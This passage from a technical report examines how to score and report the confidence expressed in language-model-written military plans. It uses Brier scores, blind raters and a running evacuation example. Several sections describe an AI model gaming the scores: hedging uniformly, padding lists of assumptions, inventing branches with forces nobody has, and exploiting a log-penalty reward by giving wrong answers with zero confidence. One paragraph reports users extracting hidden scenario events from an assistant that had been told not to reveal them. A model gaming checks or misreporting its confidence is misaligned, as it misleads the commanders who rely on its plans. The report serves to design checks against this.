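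The prompt in *COA-GPT* illustrates how implied certainty gets into a plan. It requires the overview of every course of action to "explain why it is feasible", acceptable and suitable. Losing plans therefore come with the same kind of argument as winning ones. Goecks and Waytowich scored the battles but not the explanations. Anyone repeating the experiment could have readers infer a probability of success from each overview and compare those probabilities with the share of battles won.

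The choice of simulated enemy can change whether a draft's statements appear right. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, tested model-written plans against an enemy that predicted the movements of important units and reacted to them. This enemy suppressed the planned force 31.8 percent more on average than a rule-based enemy did. A draft that looked well calibrated against the rule-based enemy could easily look overconfident against the predictive one.

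The simulated outcome sometimes depends on how good the plan looks on paper. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) covers 50 scenarios, including humanitarian evacuations, and checks courses of action with both a doctrine rubric and a simple combat model. The paper acknowledges the limits of both checks. The combat model multiplies each side's raw strength by a quality score and by how well the plan fits doctrine, so a scorer who treated a simulated win as separate confirmation of a good rubric score would be counting much the same judgment twice.

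For the evacuation, a simulation could show how a late bus affects the loading of a ship, which is hard to work out by hand. It couldn't show how likely the militia is to interfere, because if the designers set that chance at 20 percent, the militia will interfere in about 20 percent of runs. If the true success rate in the simulation were 54 percent, 50 independent runs would estimate it with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 200 runs would reduce that to about 3.5. More runs wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about the militia, so the scorer should run the COA under several assumptions and report the range of results.

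Exercises replace the scripted enemy with people, but the organizers still control many of the events. In the third DASH trial, staff introduced weather problems such as airfield closures by hand. If organizers close a port so that the staff can practice losing it, a draft's 90 percent estimate that the port would stay open looks wrong for a reason unrelated to the evidence behind it. The scorer should leave out events that the organizers imposed and score those that came from the players' decisions.

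### Historical cases and expert ratings

Scorers can test a language model on complete historical operations with known outcomes, but its training data probably describes them. If a scorer gives a model the documents available before the evacuation of Saigon in 1975, the model may plan for helicopters because its training data described how shelling closed the airfield to planes. The draft would look cautious, but the model would have no such knowledge of the outcome when planning a future evacuation.

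Telling the model not to use information it has is not a dependable fix. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant built for a simulation in which players protect a site from intruders and other threats. The assistant had the scenario files, and players found that it would reveal coming events if they asked. The researchers had changed its instructions to forbid this, but their success seemed to depend on which model they used.

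Operations that took place after the model's training data ended are safer test cases, provided its web search is switched off. Changing the names and dates of an older case helps less, because the model may still recognize the events. Asking it to name the operation can reveal that it does, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that its knowledge of the events had no influence. Only the COA that was carried out has a known outcome, so if the model recommends a different one, there is no outcome to check its main prediction against.

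Experts can judge COAs that were never tried, but they may miss flaws that they would notice when using the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a US Army War College game in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system based on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan appeared valid, and the players realized only 30 minutes into the game that it ignored resource limits. This was one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. But the resource limits were there from the start, so a reviewer with a checklist could have found the problem before play began.

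Price and his coauthors found a similar gap. Most of their assistant's suggestions seemed credible to the research team, yet ten civilian volunteers resolved no more threats with it than without it. When threats came quickly, the share they investigated fell from 84 to 67 percent, probably because reading the text distracted them from the simulation. This shows that a judgment of credibility is a weak substitute for a measured outcome, but not that the suggestions were bad, since the volunteers were novices and the task was simple. One of the assistant's replies to a user was "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available," when there was only one. Simulations make such factual errors easy to catch, because anyone with the scenario file can check the statement immediately.

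Expert ratings work better when the experts commit to specific requirements before they see the draft, as they did for MA-Bench. Experts can also estimate the chance that an untried COA would have worked. A scorer can compare that estimate with the inferred probability, but should report the result as a comparison with expert opinion and never average it with results based on real outcomes.

### Keeping the outcome raters blind

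The people who decide whether a statement came true should see only the event, the deadline and the test of truth. They shouldn't know how confidently the draft was worded, because that can give them a motive to judge one way or the other. The 2012 study of inferred probabilities followed this rule. Suppose armed men stop one bus for ten minutes, ask for cigarettes and let it go. A rater who knows that the draft flatly ruled out interference by the militia may count this as interference to prove the model wrong, or dismiss it to be fair.

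The officers in a headquarters who know most about the outcome have usually read the plan, so the scorer can give the harbor records and incident logs to two officers from elsewhere. The scorer can have them rate each statement separately and let them answer "can't tell". Like the readers, they should not know whether a person or a model wrote the draft. The scorer should report how many statements remained unsettled, because these may not be a random sample. For example, a convoy missing from the records is more likely to have met trouble than one that arrived on time.

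A different person should decide whether each statement's condition was met, if possible before anyone knows the result. Otherwise it is tempting to decide that the force did not really carry out the COAs that failed.

### Predictions that change what happens

Intelligence analysts objected to Lehner and colleagues that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If the commander reroutes the buses after reading in an estimate that the militia will probably stop convoys on the coast road, a careless scorer will record the warning as a false alarm.

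Suppose an estimate gives each of 20 dangers a 70 percent chance of occurring. The commander acts on ten of the warnings, and only one of those dangers occurs. The commander ignores the other ten, and seven of those dangers occur. In total, 8 of the 20 dangers occur, or 40 percent, so the warnings look overconfident by 30 percentage points, but they look perfectly calibrated if we count only the ten that the commander ignored.

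The remedy is to include the commander's action in the warning's condition. The warning about the coast road then applies "if the convoys use the coast road without an escort", and the scorer leaves it out if they have an escort or don't use the road. The log therefore has to record what the commander did after reading each version. This is only a partial fix, because commanders probably act on the most convincing warnings, which leaves the less convincing ones to score.

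A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it describes. A confident account of COA 1 may persuade the commander to give it more ships and a larger escort, and it may succeed because of them. The wording then looks justified, although the packet supported much less when the model wrote the draft. A reviewer applying the evidence standard would still find the overconfidence by comparing the wording with what the packet supported.

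In an exercise, the headquarters can avoid the problem in both directions by having the model write a second running estimate that nobody in command reads until the end, so its wording can't affect the players' decisions. In a real operation, one officer who takes no part in the decisions should read the second estimate as it comes in and pass on any warning that could save lives. The officer should mark that statement as disclosed so that the scorer can treat it separately.

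## Calculating and reporting the score

For each statement in a plan, a scorer may have up to three numbers: the probability readers infer from the text, the probability the source packet supports, and the outcome (1 if the statement came true, 0 if it didn't). For the evacuation draft's claim that COA 1 will get 2,000 civilians out within 72 hours, readers inferred an average probability of 0.90, while the product of the planners' estimates for the port, the buses and the militia was 0.544. The choice of formula for combining these numbers matters because at least one common measure rewards overconfidence.

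### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a language model as *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. This definition suits plans well. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so the same estimate could be calibrated for logistics officers and overconfident for ministers.

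They describe the reader as a function $f(x, z)$ that takes a question $x$ and a text $z$ and gives a probability for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no statement about a plan, this is the inferred probability. If $x$ is "Will 2,000 civilians leave by sea within 72 hours?" and $z$ is the evacuation draft, the function gives 0.90 for "yes".

To measure calibration over many questions, the researchers group the forecasts by probability and compare each group's average with how often its forecasts were right. The *reader calibration error* is

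$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert ,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ forecasts, $\bar p_b$ is their average probability and $\bar y_b$ is the share that were right.

Band and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They sampled eight paragraphs on each topic, had another model merge them into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and trained Llama on the results. They then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that led a simulated reader to assign a high probability to the right answer to a related trivia question. They trained a comparison model similarly, but only for factual correctness.

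Crowdworkers then read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions, with instructions to ignore what they already knew. Reader calibration error was 0.404 for the comparison model and 0.116 for the calibrated one, although the readers' answers were right about equally often (59.6 and 60.1 percent).

The formula gives 0.404 if readers are completely sure of everything, since $1 - 0.596 = 0.404$. The readers evidently treated unhedged prose as certain, a higher confidence than the 0.90 in the evacuation example. But they were told to take the paragraphs literally, so staff officers may discount unhedged sentences more than they did. Many of the calibrated model's confidence statements were percentages, so the experiment is better evidence about numbers than about words such as "likely". The benefit was also smaller on unfamiliar material. With simulated readers, the error on biomedical questions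 fell only from 0.620 to 0.342.

Llama 2 is long outdated, and later researchers have changed the method as well as the models. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to rate each statement in a long text from 0 to 10, so its wording doesn't have to be interpreted. Yeh and colleagues rewrote a model's answers instead of retraining the model, which reduced calibration error by up to 58 percent. Their method could work with a commercial chatbot, whereas Band and colleagues' training needs access to the model's weights. But Yeh and colleagues tested it on quiz and reading questions, using three small language models in place of human readers.

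Using a model as the reader saves time but loses accuracy. In Band and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers' readings of the calibrated model's confidence correlated at 0.886 with one another but only 0.626 with Claude 2's. Models can also use phrases in ways that don't match their usual order of confidence. A table for GPT-4o in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives "almost certain" a mean probability of 0.677 and "I think" 0.710. A headquarters that uses a model as the reader should therefore have people read a sample of the same statements.

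### Why the Brier score

A *scoring rule* turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls a rule *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The *Brier score* is a proper rule that gives each statement a penalty of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is the outcome. The scorer then averages the penalties over all the statements.

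If COA 1 fails, the readers' 0.90 scores $0.90^2 = 0.81$ and the planners' 0.544 scores 0.296. If COA 1 succeeds, the scores are 0.01 and 0.208, and the overconfident draft looks better. One outcome therefore can't show which number was more reasonable. The expected score can, if the true chance of success is $q$:

$$E\big[(p - y)^2\big] = q(1 - q) + (p - q)^2 .$$

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If 0.544 is the true chance, the draft's excess expected penalty is $(0.90 - 0.544)^2$, or 0.127, added to an unavoidable 0.248. A scorer can calculate this excess before the evacuation starts, but its accuracy depends on the planners' estimate. The excess is 0.06 if the packet supports a probability of 0.65, and 0.31 if it supports 0.34.

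The 2012 study of inferred probabilities reported mean absolute error, $|p - y|$, which is easier to explain but isn't a proper scoring rule. With a true chance of 0.544, the planners' honest estimate has an expected absolute error of 0.496. The draft's 0.90 has a lower expected error, 0.465, and a claim of complete certainty has the lowest, 0.456. Absolute error is acceptable for describing old documents, but a headquarters that used it to choose between models would favor overconfident ones.

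The Brier score also has a practical meaning for decisions. Suppose a commander will order COA 1 only if its chance of success is above some threshold $t$, which is higher for commanders who worry more about a failed evacuation. Ordering COA 1 and failing costs $t$, while holding back when it would have worked costs $1 - t$. If commanders' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost of relying on the probability $p$ is

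$$\int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \ \text{ if COA 1 would fail,} \qquad \int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \ \text{ if it would work.}$$

Both are half the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar averaging to derive a training reward. In the evacuation, the draft misleads commanders whose thresholds are between 0.544 and 0.90. They would order COA 1 based on the draft's wording, but not based on the evidence. Bolder and more cautious commanders would make the same choice either way.

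The main alternative is the *log score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, and Band and colleagues trained their model with it. They didn't use it to measure human readers, because the penalty becomes infinite if even one reader gives the right answer zero probability. The choice between proper rules seems to matter less than using one at all. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained on a proper rule had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the untrained one. Brier training produced the best Brier score, and log training produced the lowest calibration error.

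### Scoring a set of statements

Suppose a headquarters has checked 20 statements from a model's drafts. Their mean inferred probability was 0.88, and 14 of them, or 70 percent, came true. The *overconfidence gap* is $0.88 - 0.70 = 0.18$.

If the statements are independent, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20}} \approx 0.10 .$$

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from −2 to 38 points. It includes zero, so the headquarters hasn't established that the model is overconfident. With about 100 independent statements, the interval would extend 9 points each way, narrow enough to distinguish an 18-point gap from zero.

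The 20 statements still give reason to suspect overconfidence. If each had an 88 percent chance of coming true, 14 or fewer would come true only about 3 percent of the time. But this calculation also assumes that the statements are independent, and statements from one plan aren't. If the port closes, the ships can't load, the 2,000 civilians don't leave and the buses may never run. One event can therefore make three statements false, and counting them as three errors exaggerates the evidence.

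A standard correction shows how much this matters. If outcomes within a plan have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ statements from that plan are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented but plausible $\rho$ of 0.3, 20 statements from one plan are worth about 3, and the standard error rises from 10 points to 27. A hundred statements, five from each of 20 plans, are worth about 45, which gives an interval of 13 points either way. Scoring more plans therefore helps much more than finding more statements in each.

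A scorer with many plans can calculate the interval without guessing $\rho$. A computer draws plans at random, with replacement, keeps all the statements from each plan it draws, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of these gaps is the interval. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* does this with forecasting questions, keeping all five forecasts for each question together. The method needs a reasonable number of plans and can't produce a useful interval from one.

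Reader calibration error needs even more data. Suppose a perfectly calibrated text has only two statements in a probability group, both at 0.90. The group's error is 0.10 if both statements are true, 0.40 if one is true and 0.90 if neither is, so its expected error is 0.16 even though the text is perfectly calibrated. With fewer than a few hundred statements, it is better to report the gap and the Brier score. The gap also shows the direction of the error, though overconfidence about the militia can cancel out excessive caution about trucks.

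### Four figures and how to game them

Averaging the four scores into one number is convenient but can hide a severe weakness in one of them. Suppose one draft scores 90 out of 100 on calibration, facts, and assumptions but 10 on branches, and another scores 70 on all four. Both average 70, but the first leaves the commander with almost no plan for failure, while the second has moderate faults throughout.

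A total also allows easy points to offset a dangerous error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reserve MA-Bench's largest penalty for "a wrong move partial credit must not offset", but a draft can earn back the same nine points by satisfying one more critically important item.

Four separate figures would be more useful. They are a proposal, as are the checks against gaming.

| Figure | What it measures | How a model could game it | Check |
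|---|---|---|---|
| Reader calibration | The overconfidence gap and the Brier score | Hedge everything equally, or add safe statements | Compare the probabilities of true and false statements, and use the same event list for every draft |
| Overstated facts | Of the uncertain reports the draft uses, the share it presents as settled | Leave the reports out, or write "reportedly" everywhere | Count omitted reports, and confirmed ones that the draft presents as doubtful |
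| Assumption coverage | Of the conditions on the planners' list, the share the draft states | List dozens of trivial assumptions | Report how many of the draft's assumptions are on the planners' list |
| Branch coverage | The share of failures with a usable branch, weighted by probability and consequence | Describe a detailed branch that uses forces nobody has | Confirm from the packet that the forces are available |

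The easiest way to game the gap is to hedge every statement equally. A model that always hedges at 70 percent has no gap if 70 percent of its statements come true. The Brier score, where lower is better, partly exposes this. If readers assign a probability of 0.70 to every statement, the score is 0.21. If a second model's wording leads them to assign 0.95 to half the statements and 0.45 to the rest, and both levels are calibrated, the gap is still zero but the Brier score is 0.15.

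A more direct check is the *AUROC*, which *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Counting ties as half, it is 0.5 for the equal hedger and about 0.80 for the second model. Yona and colleagues report that models' confidence signals usually reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. Even in that range, many wrong answers have confidence as high as correct ones. In their simulation, a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25 to 5 percent.

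Trivial assumptions can make the important ones hard to find. A draft that lists 30 assumptions, including all four that the evacuation depends on, has complete coverage, but only 13 percent of the assumptions on its list matter. A commander in a hurry may miss the sentence about the militia between "personnel will follow orders" and "radios will work".

Some measures encourage vagueness. Yeh and colleagues propose *Faithfulness Divergence*, a penalty that is larger when readers agree closely about what a text means. In their test, the penalty was 0.486 for wrong answers that readers put at 66 percent on average, with little agreement, and 0.550 for correct answers that readers put at 45 percent, with more agreement. This order may be reasonable for the measure's purpose, which is to capture how surprised an audience will be. In a plan, however, the measure would penalize a cautious sentence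 that proved true more than a false one that nobody could interpret.

Gaming is a bigger risk if someone trains a model on the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward from Damani and colleagues at MIT, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence. If the model's best answer has an even chance of being right and it states 50 percent, its expected reward is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. With a log penalty, the expected reward would be $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so the model would do better to give a definitely wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. The equivalent in planning is a useless COA that the draft describes as hopeless. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates this kind of exploitation on practical datasets.

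### A study that researchers could run now

Testing whether a model's tone carries information about the quality of its planning doesn't require waiting for real operations. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released MA-Bench's briefs with a verdict on every item. The main set has 540 briefs from 16 models and about 8,500 verdicts on whether a brief made a particular mistake, about 2,300 of which were "yes". Researchers could rate how decisive the relevant passages are and compare the ratings with the verdicts.

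1. For each brief and each listed mistake, find the passage that the verdict concerns. The released quotations won't be enough, because the grader quotes evidence only for the items it lists as failed, and for these items "failed" means that the brief avoided the mistake. If a brief doesn't discuss the matter at all, leave that pair out.
2. Set aside any item that defines the mistake by its wording, such as treating an assessment as confirmed fact. Firm wording would predict those mistakes by definition.
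3. Remove orders, then have raters who don't know the model or the verdict score each passage from 0 to 1. A judge model can rate all of them and people a sample.
4. Subtract each model's average rating, since some models sound firmer throughout, and compare only passages that concern the same item.

Comparing within items matters because the meaning of a hedge changes with the task. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.5 for most models. If researchers pooled all ten scenarios, tone could seem informative only because some scenarios are easier than others.

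The study should test its rating rules before scoring. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.498, but rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers. Those definitions put a plain declarative in the same class as "likely", so "The port is open" and "The port is likely open" would count as equally firm. The study needs a separate class for flat statements in plans. Prompts for judge models also differ in how they score admissions of ignorance. The prompt in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives 0 to an answer that avoids the question, while the *MetaFaith* prompt gives it 1. The study should report admissions of ignorance separately.

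The main result would be an AUROC, here the probability that a passage without the mistake sounds firmer than one with it. Tone carries information if the whole 95 percent interval, calculated by resampling the ten scenarios, is above 0.5. The AUROC should probably be at least 0.65 to help a staff officer decide which sentences to check. A result clearly below 0.5 would be worse than no information, because the models would tend to sound firmer where they were wrong.

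A null result is quite likely. *MRI-Eval* (2026) analyzed 5,460 answers by four models to questions about MRI physics and scanners. Hedging didn't predict which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. If MA-Bench gave the same result, officers would have a good reason to ignore tone when choosing what to check.

Errors in the verdicts would also move the result toward 0.5. If a fifth of the verdicts in each group were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.62. Since planners and the grader often disagreed about mistakes, a few planners should recheck a random sample of a few hundred verdicts before anyone concludes that tone is uninformative.

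### A one-page report form

The form below is filled in for the evacuation draft. The track record uses the invented set of 20 statements.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Evacuation plan, COA 1, first draft, unedited |
| Source | Model, prompt, packet version and time of writing |
| Readers | Three staff officers who had not seen the packet |
| Main statement | If the commander adopts COA 1, at least 2,000 civilians leave by sea within 72 hours |
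| Inferred probability | 0.90 (readers ranged from 0.85 to 0.95) |
| Packet support | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.65 with other reasonable estimates) |
| Difference | 36 points too confident (25 to 56) |
| Outcome and Brier score | Pending |
| Overstated facts | 3 of 3: port, buses, militia |
| Assumption coverage | 0 of 4: port, buses, militia, ships |
| Branch coverage | 0 percent; no alternative if the port closes, the buses fail or the militia interferes |
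| Model's track record | 14 of 20 statements true, mean inferred probability 0.88; gap of 18 points (−2 to 38 if independent); number of plans |
| Correct first | "The militia will not interfere", because the packet's two reports conflict |
| Scorer | Name, date and any statements left unsettled |

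## How readers respond to confident plans, and how to rewrite them

A scorer who has filled in the form knows which sentence to correct first. The next step is to reword it so that readers interpret it correctly. The right wording depends on how people respond to confident text, and much of the evidence on this comes from civilians judging answers to quiz questions.

### What confident text does to its readers

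In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions that a language model had answered. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. They couldn't see the model's internal confidence, so they had to judge mostly from the prose.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The readers' AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.60. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are outdated, but the experiment mainly shows that a model's ordinary prose conveys little of its uncertainty to readers.

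In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Openings such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, as they should. Longer explanations raised it, even though readers of the longest ones were no better at spotting wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 when the model gave no explanation). A model can easily write another page in support of COA 1, and that page may persuade a commander without adding evidence.

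When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. This was probably because readers knew when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to correct it. A commander is better placed to correct it, because he or she can send someone to check the port.

Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Readers used to more reliable chatbots would look overconfident on these questions. This weakens the evidence that people generally trust models too much, but not the finding about length.

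Citations may not protect readers either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes earlier controlled studies and reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. "The port is open (Annex B)" could mislead readers more than the original sentence if Annex B contains only the two-day-old report.

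### Whether military readers are different

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the closest experiment that year with a military sample. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. The cadets made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

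This is mildly encouraging, but the cadets had volunteered for a short survey and had never served on a planning staff. The researchers also surveyed the public before the cadets, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from nationality or growing familiarity with AI. An algorithm's assessment of a target is also much easier to question than five fluent sentences about an evacuation.

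Experienced officials are overconfident even without a model's help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports how 1,894 national security officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. The officials came from more than forty countries and were studying at four defense colleges, and 73 percent were active-duty military. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering "50 percent" to everything.

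The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever a question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely the reverse was. Over 280 questions in such pairs, the two groups' average estimates summed to 110 percent instead of 100. A draft that describes only how COA 1 succeeds may trigger the same tendency, so it is worth asking a commander's staff how likely the plan is to fail as well as how likely it is to work.

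The officials gave quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and weren't reading plans, so the study can't show how much an assertive draft would add to their confidence. Its results still make it unsafe to assume that senior readers will automatically discount one.

### Does stated uncertainty make officials hesitate?

Many officers would object to adding doubts to a recommendation, because commanders have to act on incomplete information and every qualification gives them another reason to wait. Villanueva and his coauthors reflect this concern in their advice to brief the answer and keep the working in reserve.

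Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, also value decisiveness. They draw on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought a commander should see the truth of a confused situation quickly and follow it with determination. But they are defending the commander's own judgment, which they fear will give way to deference toward AI. A commander can hardly exercise that judgment on a draft that leaves out the doubts.

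The opposing view is that a clear recommendation can include its conditions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of General McChrystal, who in 2009 recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The best available option can still be a poor one. President Obama needed to know whether the improvement justified sending the soldiers, which the report did not explicitly address. "COA 1 is the lowest-risk option" similarly leaves out whether the reduction in risk justifies what COA 1 requires.

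In the most relevant experiment, Friedman and colleagues also gave national security officials fictional proposals, such as a hostage rescue, and stated the probabilities either in words ("likely") or in numbers ("65 percent"). The officials rated their support for acting and for waiting on seven-point scales. One group of 199 officials saw a single version of the hostage rescue with middling odds.

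| Average rating, 199 officials | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for acting | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Both differences are about half a standard deviation, so the numbers made these officials noticeably more cautious. Another group of 208 officials saw three kinds of proposal with good, middling and poor odds. Numbers lowered their support for acting by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance. Their support fell by 0.92 points for the hostage rescue with middling odds, but by only 0.19 for the one with good odds. Among 1,458 civilians, the overall drop was 0.45 points.

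Those who worry about hesitation can fairly cite the first group, but the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when a staff adds conditions to a plan that had none. It compared two ways of stating uncertainty and had no version that left it out. The words may also have conveyed better odds than the numbers. The numerical version replaced "likely" with 65 percent and "very likely" with 80 percent, but the median respondent in the survey that Liu and Cohan reproduced took "likely" to mean 70 percent. Some of the caution may have come from readers learning that the odds were worse than they had thought.

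Caution is also most useful when the odds are middling, as they are for COA 1. Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how much harm the delay does. An hour spent calling the harbor master does little harm to a 72-hour operation, but a lost day could ruin it. It therefore makes sense to state a decision time along with the doubts, so the commander knows how long there is to resolve them.

Stating the condition a plan depends on is more useful than hedging, because the reader can act on a condition. A reader who sees "the bus contract is unsigned" instead of "the buses will probably run" can send someone to get it signed.

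### The evacuation passage, rewritten

The original draft has 33 words. This version has 47:

> We recommend COA 1, the faster option, which would evacuate 2,000 civilians by sea within 72 hours. It needs an open port (the last report is two days old), host-nation buses (the contract is unsigned) and militia restraint (reports conflict). If ships or buses turn back, we recommend switching to the airfield by hour 30.

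| Original | Rewrite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "COA 1 moves 2,000 civilians out" | "We recommend COA 1" | The recommendation is explicit, and the 2,000 civilians are now its goal instead of a forecast |
| "The port is open" | "an open port (last report two days old)" | The commander can see how old the evidence is and ask for a newer report |
| "Host-nation buses carry evacuees" | "host-nation buses (contract unsigned)" | The plan's dependence on the contract is visible, and somebody can act on it |
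| "The militia will not interfere" | "militia restraint (reports conflict)" | The prediction becomes a condition, with the state of the evidence beside it |
| "the lowest-risk option" | "the faster option" | The comparison table gives COA 1 the higher score for speed but the lower one for safety |
| Nothing | "If ships or buses turn back, switch to the airfield by hour 30" | The commander gets a warning sign, a branch and a deadline |

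The rewrite tells the commander that the port report is stale and that the militia reports conflict, without using "may", "might" or "probably". A program that counts hedges would score it no higher than the original, and a judge that rates tone might still rate every clause as decisive.

The last sentence is accurate only if the headquarters has prepared the airlift. A model instructed to add a branch may invent one, so somebody has to check that the aircraft exist. The airfield also helps little if the buses never run. The passage should mention army trucks if they are available, and otherwise include the words "no substitute for the buses" rather than a made-up alternative. The list of conditions omits ship availability because the navy has confirmed it in this version of the example.

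A commander may also want the odds. Reasonable estimates from the packet ranged from 0.34 to 0.65, so the staff could add, "We put success by sea at between one in three and two in three." The officials' reactions to numbers suggest that this sentence would lower support for COA 1. It still belongs in the passage if knowing the odds would change the commander's choice.

No published study appears to have tested a rewrite like this on officers, but the test would be simple. One group would read the original and another the rewrite, and both would say which COA the staff recommends and how likely the text makes success by sea sound. The rewrite works if nearly everyone still names COA 1 and the inferred probability falls from 0.90 toward the 0.54 that the packet supports. If readers of the rewrite can't tell which COA the staff recommends, the critics of hedging are right about this passage.

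### Asking or training the model to express doubt

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for wording that matches its confidence. Liu and colleagues found prompts that helped ordinary models do this, including one that told the model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty. Gani and colleagues tried such prompts on reasoning models in 2026. The answers became more accurate, but average faithfulness, meaning how well the wording matched the model's confidence, barely changed under all three ways of estimating confidence.

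The scores were for the models' reasoning steps, not finished documents, so a prompt might still improve the text that a commander sees. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* gives some support for this. In its tests on answers, a similar prompt raised faithfulness modestly but made two small models slightly less accurate. With the prompt, GPT-5's faithfulness score was still only 0.61.

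The paper's own method trains the model. For each question, the model writes several answers and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. Training rewards it when those scores match its real confidence, estimated from how consistent the answers are. The model also predicts how well its scores will match. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted share of matching sentences and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual share, the faithfulness part of the training signal for an answer with above-average faithfulness is multiplied by

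$$1 + Z, \qquad Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2 .$$

For example, if 80 percent of the sentences match, the multiplier is 1.99 when the model predicted 70 percent and 1.51 when it predicted 10 percent. The model thus learns most from faithful answers whose faithfulness it judged correctly. A second model then turns the confidence scores into hedges suited to the context.

The table gives average faithfulness (cMFG*) over ten datasets, with accuracy in brackets.

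| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (55%) |
| Prompt | 0.67 (28%) | 0.63 (51%) |
| Earlier fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 (31%) | 0.67 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 (40%) | 0.51 (59%) |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| With the multiplier, then rewritten as hedges | 0.82 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Training clearly works better than prompting, and it generalized well from 2,000 trivia questions to mathematics and science. But the researchers tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a headquarters that rents a commercial chatbot can't retrain it. Training also matches the model's wording to its own confidence, so a model that confidently misreads the packet will still state its mistake firmly.

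Yeh and colleagues edit the finished text instead of retraining the model. They estimate the confidence behind an answer, correct it using a record of which past answers were right, and look up hedges that readers would take to mean roughly the corrected probability. A language model then rewrites the answer with one of those hedges. This method worked better than asking a model to hedge, and it still reduced calibration error when the correction came from a different dataset.

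The method needs a record of which statements were right and wrong, and planning does not yet have one. A log of running estimates could eventually provide it. Even then, the method would produce "The port is probably open", which is better than the original but still leaves out how old the report is.

All of these methods can put hedges in the wrong places. Gani and colleagues found that a Llama model trained to reason at length had a decisiveness of 0.46 on graduate-level questions, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version, even though its internal confidence was slightly higher. If the same pattern appeared in a plan, a commander would read more doubts without learning which ones matter. A scorer can check for misplaced hedges by comparing the hedged sentences with the doubtful passages in the packet.

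### Templates, reviewers and training for people

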